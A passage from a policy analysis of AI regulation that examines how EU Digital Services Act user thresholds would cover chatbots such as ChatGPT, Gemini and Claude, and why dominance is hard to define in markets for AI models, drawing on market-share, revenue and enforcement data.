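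Sensor Tower's worldwide estimates from May 2026 give a rough idea of who might be next. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, and OpenAI declared 159.1 million European search users for the preceding winter, or about 14.5 per cent as many. With the same ratio, Gemini would have about 96 million in Europe and Claude about 35 million. Gemini would be well above the threshold and Claude somewhat below it. (The ratio mixes two ways of counting and could easily differ between the products.)

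Other AI tools come under the DSA because they are part of a designated service. Google's AI summaries appear in Google Search, which has 364 million European users. xAI's chatbot Grok is part of X, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the risks Grok creates there. The same model can therefore be subject to top-tier duties inside a social network but not as a separate app. Anthropic had the highest-ranked model in November 2026, but Claude was not in the top tier. Grok was partly covered because of X's 115 million users.

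ChatGPT might eventually become a gatekeeper under the DMA too, a possibility Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer consider far-fetched. OpenAI easily passes the €75 billion valuation test, because investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025. But a company is presumed to have an entrenched position only after three years above the user thresholds. Judging by OpenAI's own counts, 2025 was the first such year for ChatGPT search, so the presumption could not apply before 2028. The Commission could act sooner after an investigation, and it can impose a smaller set of duties on a company that it expects to become entrenched.

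### Whether the heavier duties reduced harm

There is no evidence about ChatGPT yet because its duties have not begun. Services that entered the top tier earlier have had duties since 2023 or 2024. By 24 July 2026, the European Commission had designated 26 services, opened formal proceedings over 12 of them, and fined three.

| Service | Monthly EU users | Designated | Proceedings opened | Fine |
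|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 115.1 million | April 2023 | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 |
| Temu | 75 million | May 2024 | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | 104.3 million | April 2023 | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 |

Temu's fine is the most relevant to AI. The Commission fined the online marketplace for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A regulator can therefore enforce a duty to assess risks, even if the law lets the company decide how. But the case took 19 months, and the one against AliExpress took 28. An AI developer would probably replace its model several times before a case that long ended.

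Companies sometimes changed their behaviour much sooner. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and by August it had made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU. LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to less than three months after the Commission asked about it. Both cases concerned a specific feature that the company could easily switch off, whereas a dangerous ability spread throughout a model's parameters would be harder to remove.

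Fines have been only loosely related to a service's number of users. YouTube has more European users than any other service on the list, yet the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against any of Google's five services, while it had fined three much smaller services. This suggests that, in practice, officials use the number of users to decide which services to watch, then punish based on conduct.

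Audits provide limited information about harm. They check whether a company has met its duties under the Act and kept its promises in codes of conduct. A company can pass by completing its risk assessment correctly, even if its users are no safer. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the incentive that Bullock fears in Illinois.

Outside researchers could provide better evidence. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using its right to data to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But access has been slow. PPC Land reports that Germany's national authority had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six.

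The enforcement record shows that the duties changed some products and exposed some poor risk assessments, but not how many people avoided harm. A stronger test would compare the same service inside and outside the EU before and after its duties began, for example by measuring how often children saw harmful videos. But companies sometimes apply European changes worldwide, which would hide part of the effect.

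### What happens below the line

A threshold based on users also creates difficulties for services just under it. The video site XNXX reports exactly 45 million European users, and the gaming platform Roblox reports 46.6 million. A pornography site with 44 million users presumably exposes children to much the same risks, but it does not have to carry out the same assessments or pay for an audit. (The DSA's basic duties, such as handling reports of illegal content, still apply.)

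The Commission can revoke a designation after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a year. In May 2025 it revoked the designation of the adult site Stripchat, whose extra duties ended four months later. On the day of the revocation, it also opened proceedings over Stripchat's earlier conduct, and it issued preliminary findings in March 2026. A service therefore remains responsible for what it did while it was large, even after it shrinks. An AI law could copy this rule, so that a developer that lost its customers after an accident would still have to answer for the accident.

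### Slower tests in Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany also designate powerful digital companies, but their authorities have to assess each company's market position. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" if the company has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. The authority took nearly nine months to designate Google in search, from January to October 2025. The designation included Google's AI summaries but left out the Gemini assistant for now.

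Germany's competition authority looks for "paramount significance" across several markets, and considers factors such as a company's money, data and control over access to customers. It has designated Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Companies can appeal only to the Federal Court of Justice, which removes a round of litigation. In both countries a designation lasts five years, so neither system would suit a market in which the leading model can change within weeks.

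These tests can account for whether customers have alternatives, which a user count cannot. They are therefore more useful for outages and withdrawn models than for bad advice.

### Using a user count for AI safety

The DSA's threshold would work best for AI if the law counted all of a chatbot's users, including those who never trigger a search. The law would also need to count people who reach the model through other companies' products, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot.

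Even a perfect count of users would not identify dangerous models that have few users, such as Mythos 5 or a model kept for internal research. In Europe, the AI Act covers these models, and its heavier duties depend mainly on capability.

The AI Act and the DSA can therefore apply to the same developer for different reasons. OpenAI has to test its strongest models because of what they can do. From January it must also examine how ChatGPT affects voters, children and people in distress, because so many Europeans use it. A small developer with an equally capable model would have only the first set of duties. If its chatbot became popular, it would acquire the second set without the Commission having to prove that it was dominant. It could be more than a year before those duties applied, going by ChatGPT's timetable.

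## Whether dominance can be defined in markets for AI models

The European Commission could count ChatGPT's users without deciding which products compete with it. A law aimed at dominant developers would require that decision, because an authority must define a market before anyone can calculate a company's share of it.

Competition authorities and European telecom regulators define markets with the same price test. They start with a narrow group of products and widen it until a single seller of the whole group could profitably raise the price by 5 or 10 per cent.

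Suppose an authority starts with AI coding tools and imagines a single seller of them all, which keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of running the model. A 10 per cent price rise would be profitable if the seller lost less than 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or about 14 per cent, of its sales. If 20 per cent of programmers would respond by pasting their code into a general chatbot instead, the rise would be unprofitable, so chatbots belong in the market too. A developer with half the sales of coding tools might have only a tenth of that larger market, and would no longer look dominant.

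### Why the price test works badly for AI models

The test is easiest to apply when prices are fairly steady. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 21 per cent in a single month in autumn 2026. Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, a corporate-card company that can see what its customers pay. A developer that kept its price the same that month would have become 27 per cent more expensive relative to the average (1 ÷ 0.79), and an authority would have to decide whether that counts as a price rise.

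Some of the fall probably came from businesses choosing cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. Developers seldom change the price of a closed model, one whose parameters they keep private. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found such changes in only 1.8 per cent of its weekly observations. Yet the lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 1,000-fold in two years, because new models kept undercutting old ones.

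Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, also estimated that when a company raises the price of a model it hosts by 10 per cent, its sales of that model fall by slightly more than 10 per cent. If they fall by 11 per cent, the increase is profitable for any host with a profit margin below about 81 per cent. Taken literally, this makes every model at every host a separate market, even when a competitor hosts the identical model.

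That can't be right, because the estimate comes from day-to-day price changes and customers often need longer to switch. But if an authority waited a year to see where customers went, several new models would also have affected their choices, and the authority could hardly tell which customers had left because of the price.

Many customers care more about quality than price. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text on OpenRouter while costing six times as much as open ones. The European Commission's 2024 guidance on market definition allows an authority to consider a small fall in quality instead of a rise in price. For AI models, the authority would need to know what counts as a small fall. In Demirer and colleagues' data, a model that scores one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index costs about 4 per cent more, so a 10 per cent price rise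 corresponds to about two and a half points. But the economists caution that the step from 20 to 21 may not matter as much to customers as the step from 60 to 61. Someone translating menus might not notice a loss of quality that would seriously hinder a programmer.

An authority cannot test a 10 per cent price rise on free chatbots, because their price is zero. It could instead ask how many people would leave if OpenAI showed more advertisements or allowed fewer free messages, but it would have to choose the number of advertisements arbitrarily. Paid products are also difficult to test because their prices may be too low to last. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. Customers who accept a 10 per cent rise from a subsidised price might refuse the same rise from a price that covers costs. The test would then make the market look narrower than it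 will be once the subsidy ends.

### Customers with several suppliers

A developer has less power over customers who already use its competitors. Kharazian reports that 44.8 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 per cent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) must therefore have paid both, or half of those that bought AI. The same calculation with the January figures in Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) gives a minimum of 8.6 per cent.

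A customer with two accounts may still do most of its work through one. Demirer and colleagues studied how firms used models on Microsoft's Azure cloud until mid-2025. About half used more than one model in a given month, but most of those sent over 90 per cent of their work to one. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models then, so this is better evidence of how firms choose models than of how they choose suppliers. A second account probably makes it easier to leave a supplier, but an authority would need to see customers move their work before concluding that they could.

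Chatbots, programming interfaces and coding tools may also be separate markets. Customers of a programming interface build software on a model and pay for each token, while most chatbot users pay nothing. Programmers tend to choose models near the frontier, and translators use much weaker ones. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series took business mainly from older Sonnets, which suggests that many customers didn't see other developers' models as close substitutes.

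Market boundaries can also be geographical. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compares visits to the websites of seven chatbots. ChatGPT led in most countries in September, but Gemini was slightly ahead in Italy. DeepSeek had 73 per cent of the visits in China, although the comparison leaves out the most popular Chinese chatbots.

### Each leader's share under different definitions

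The study of the GDPR measured concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The best available market-share estimates come from organisations with different methods and interests. Momentic, a marketing agency, reports estimates by the web-analytics company Similarweb. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates of users. For business spending, Tully, Redfern and colleagues at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025). Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025).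 Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), by the payments company Slash, covers only Slash's own customers, and Slash doesn't say how many there are.

The index in the last column is calculated from their shares. It is a range or a minimum where the publisher did not list every company.

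| Possible market | Leader | Second | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot website visits, worldwide, October 2026 | OpenAI, 56.6% | Google, 24.7% | 3,970 |
| Chatbot website visits, United States, October 2026 | OpenAI, 62.9% | Google, 16.5% | 4,460 |
| Users of AI assistants, May 2026 | OpenAI, 46.4% | Google, 27.7% | 3,030–3,160 |
| Business spending on model interfaces, 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | OpenAI, 27% | 2,770–2,910 |
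| Models for coding, 2025 | Anthropic, 54% | OpenAI, 21% | At least 3,360 |
| Large companies' spending on models, January 2026 | OpenAI, about 56% | Not given | At least 3,140 |
| Spending at one payments company, June 2026 | OpenAI, 49.9% | Anthropic, 47.6% | 4,760 |
| Spending at the same company, July 2026 | Anthropic, 67.9% | OpenAI, 30.0% | 5,500 |

The market is highly concentrated under every definition, but the leader depends on the definition. OpenAI leads among consumers, and Anthropic leads in coding. In general business spending, which company appears to lead depends on whom the researchers asked and when.

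The two venture capital firms published their surveys less than two months apart, and each ranked its own portfolio company first. Differences in whom they surveyed could explain this without bias. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that make coding tools, which are some of Anthropic's best customers, and surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Tully and colleagues included start-ups. An authority would also have to choose which customers to count, and OpenAI and Anthropic would each have a reason to argue for the definition that made the other look dominant.

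Revenue produces another ranking. If Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 made up the whole market, Anthropic would have a 63 per cent share. But Google sells models too, and it doesn't report their revenue separately from the rest of its cloud revenue, which Xinhua put at $30.71 billion that quarter. If more than 55 per cent of that came from AI models, Google would be first.

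Google may also lead in interface traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, put Google's traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, roughly twice what OpenAI's interface handled in March. An authority couldn't calculate market shares from these figures without a comparable one for Anthropic.

Computing power is even harder to measure, because developers don't publish comparable totals. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with an "immense compute advantage", and its xAI models accounted for two of the three largest known training runs in May. Yet only 6.3 per cent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI in October. A test based on compute might therefore classify a company as dominant even though few businesses rely on it.

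### How long a lead lasts

| Measure | Leader in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI | The lead has passed repeatedly between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since spring 2024 |
| Business use | OpenAI | Anthropic overtook it between mid-2025 and spring 2026, depending on the measure |
| Consumer use | OpenAI | No change |

According to Demirer and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each led the Artificial Analysis index for about a year. Anthropic and then Google took the lead in 2024, and the lead changed hands faster after that. In autumn 2026, Google lost first place to Anthropic within three weeks.

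It is less clear when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business use. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic ahead by mid-2025, with 32 per cent of use to OpenAI's 25 per cent. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) dates the change to April 2026, when 34.4 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that Ramp counts a business as a customer if it makes any payment during the month, so a company that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million. Slash measures dollars spent, and by that measure Anthropic's share rose by 20 percentage points between June and July.

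Designating a company takes much longer than some of these leads last. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) needed nearly nine months to designate Google in search. Suppose a lead lasts four months on average and is equally likely to end in any month. The chance that a company keeps its lead for all nine months is (3/4)⁹, or about 8 per cent. If a lead lasts two years on average, the chance is (23/24)⁹, or 68 per cent. A slow procedure might therefore work for leads among business customers and would probably work for leads among consumers. If the aim were to regulate the company with the most capable model, the regulator would almost always designate the wrong one.

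### Are users and computing power harder to win than benchmarks?

ChatGPT is the best evidence that an early lead among consumers can last. Its website drew between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits in each of the 16 months to October 2026, however well competitors' models scored. Among large companies, Wang and colleagues found that 65 per cent preferred to buy AI from an established supplier when they could, and thought that switching was becoming more expensive.

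But although ChatGPT did not lose visits, its share of visits to the seven chatbots fell from 76.5 per cent in February 2025 to 53.7 per cent in May 2026, then rose to 56.6 per cent by October. Most of the new visits went to Gemini and Claude. Claude's visits more than doubled, from 290 million in February 2026 to 614 million in March. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell similarly, from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026, according to the analytics firm Apptopia (Fortune, 2026).

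Businesses have been less loyal. About one in 25 of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in January 2025, and nearly one in two did by October 2026. Ramp (2026) reported that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. Ramp calls switching costs minimal, while Wang and colleagues say they are rising. Both may be right, because a programmer can change coding tools in an afternoon, but a bank that has connected a model to its records and tested it for months can't replace it that quickly.

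Distribution through existing products helps AI developers less than one might expect. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* points out that Google includes Gemini in the office software it already sells to most businesses. But Gemini's share of chatbot visits fell from 28.6 to 24.7 per cent between June and October 2026. Microsoft's Copilot had 0.7 per cent, even though Microsoft owns Windows. These figures count only website visits, so they leave out people who use the assistants inside other software. Wang and colleagues found that Copilot was the most popular workplace chatbot at large companies.

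The case that computing power protects the leaders is somewhat stronger. On OpenRouter, the number of companies that had released closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number with open models grew to 75. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek had expected this pattern of few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it. But a developer can rent computing power. Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's data during a period of frequent outages and usage limits, then got more capacity through a deal with Musk's SpaceX. The deal relieved the shortage but left Anthropic relying on a competitor's owner.

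The evidence supports a lasting lead for OpenAI among consumers, and probably a lasting advantage for the small group of companies with enough computing power. It doesn't support a lasting lead among businesses. Even the group of leading companies can change. DeepSeek had the second-largest share of chatbot visits in February 2025, at 12.1 per cent, but its share had fallen to 3.5 per cent by October 2026.

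### What competition authorities have worried about

Competition authorities have paid more attention to the companies that supply, fund or partner with AI developers than to any developer's market share. In a 2024 review, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments that linked AI developers to six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. That July, the British, European and American authorities jointly warned that a few companies might control scarce inputs such as chips, that large digital companies might extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships might let those large companies influence their competitors.

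None of this was a finding that a developer was dominant in AI models. When Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend terms that kept competing chatbots off WhatsApp, it was concerned about Meta's power in messaging. This kind of case is easier to bring, because an authority can define the messaging market without settling what competes with a language model. But it is of little use for safety. Meta had one of the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, but its control of WhatsApp doesn't show whether its models are dangerous.

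### Whose size counts when a developer has a large backer

Most leading developers outside the technology giants depend on one or more of them. Microsoft is OpenAI's best-known backer. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and supplies the chips and data centres for much of its training. Google, which develops Gemini, has also invested in Anthropic.

Federal Trade Commission staff studied these three partnerships in a January 2025 report. They found that the cloud companies had gained a share of revenue and rights to consultation or some control, and that the developers had to spend much of the invested money on their backers' cloud services. A cloud company can therefore have a good deal of influence over a developer without owning it.

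British merger law calls this "material influence", and the CMA applied the test to the same partnerships. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, after a 15-month inquiry, it found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic's British business was too small.

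Whether an authority treats companies as one because of influence or only because of control could change who is dominant. In Tully and colleagues' figures for business spending, Anthropic had 40 per cent and Google 21 per cent. If an authority treated them as one company because of Google's investment, their combined share would be 61 per cent, well above the 50 per cent that European courts treat as evidence of dominance. The concentration index would rise by 2 × 40 × 21, or 1,680 points. But Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so the authority would have to count Anthropic's sales twice or choose between its backers. Google and Anthropic also compete hard for the same customers, which would be unlikely if one controlled the other.

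Counting only companies under common control, as SB 53 does, avoids that problem but lets a start-up with a rich minority investor count as small. A developer's reported revenue from cloud sales also depends on its accounting. If customers pay a cloud company $600 million for a developer's models and the cloud company keeps a fifth, the developer may report either $600 million or $480 million, and only the larger figure passes the $500 million threshold. A law should specify which figure to use, because Anthropic and OpenAI count such sales differently.

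How a safety law measures a developer's size should depend on why size matters. If the aim is to find developers that can afford precautions, the law should count the money and computing power they get from backers, including backers that don't control them. If the aim is to protect the public from a failure that reaches many people, the law should count everyone who uses the model, through any cloud. An order to withdraw a model has to go to every company that can switch it off, which may include three cloud companies as well as the developer.

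### Rules for a market that keeps moving

Legislators can use a fixed numerical threshold to avoid defining a market, or they can define a market and revisit the definition often. Based on the figures above, these rules would cover very different companies.

| Rule | Companies covered in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| More than 300 million monthly website visitors | OpenAI and Google |
| More than $500 million in yearly revenue | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several others |
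| Most business customers, checked every January | OpenAI |
| Most business customers, checked every month | Anthropic |
| Most business customers for three years in a row | None |
| Most chatbot users for three years in a row | OpenAI |

User counts are quick to collect and hard to dispute, but they suit consumer products better than business ones. Claude had 119 million website visitors in September 2026, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 493 million, yet more businesses in Ramp's data paid for Claude than for ChatGPT. A bank's customers might also depend on Claude every day through the bank's own services without visiting Claude's website.

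Triggers based on revenue can miss growing dependence on a developer when prices fall. If a developer halves its price and customers use twice as many tokens, its revenue stays the same, but customers may depend on it twice as much. A trigger based on research spending avoids this problem, but it also covers companies that spend heavily and have few customers. Research spending is therefore a poor guide to dependence but a reasonable one to who might build the next frontier model.

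Persistence tests, like the three-year requirement in Europe's gatekeeper rules, prevent a regulator from reacting to a brief success. They also exclude companies during their fastest growth. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose from about 4 to 45 per cent in 21 months, but a three-year test based on that measure could not cover it before spring 2029. The same company can also pass on one measure and fail on another. ChatGPT had more than half of all visits in Similarweb's figures throughout 2026, but Sensor Tower put its share of users below half from about January.

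The outcome of an annual review can depend heavily on its date. In Ramp's figures for January 2026, OpenAI led Anthropic by 35.9 to 19.5 per cent, so a review that month would have left OpenAI with the leader's duties for the whole year, even though Anthropic overtook it in April. Monthly reviews would follow the market better but might move the duties back and forth. Averaging shares over several months would reduce this switching, as would a lower threshold for ending the duties than for imposing them. Under a single threshold of 25 per cent of chatbot visits, Gemini would have been covered by April 2026 and released in October. If a company had to stay below 20 per cent for a year before its duties ended, Gemini would still be covered.

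Someone must also have the power to act on a review. California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, though the Parliament and member states can object. This is faster, but it gives companies and governments an ongoing reason to lobby the Commission.

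Expiry dates require those who want to keep a rule to justify it. They suit duties that follow from market position, since the position may not last. But if a designation lasts 18 months and each renewal takes nine, the regulator spends half of each designation deciding whether to renew it. A company whose designation is about to end also has a reason to delay an expensive precaution in the hope that the designation lapses. Legislators should not let duties on a dangerous model expire this way, because the model doesn't become safer when its developer loses customers.

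Finally, a regulator could have the power to designate a company that no formula covers, such as a developer with few users whose model runs a country's emergency dispatch. The regulator would need to give reasons a court could check, and the duties would have to apply during any appeal. Regulators can also make mistakes when they have this discretion. When the American government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that several models the order did not cover could find the same software flaws. A regulator with this power should therefore have to test comparable models from other developers before singling out one company, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
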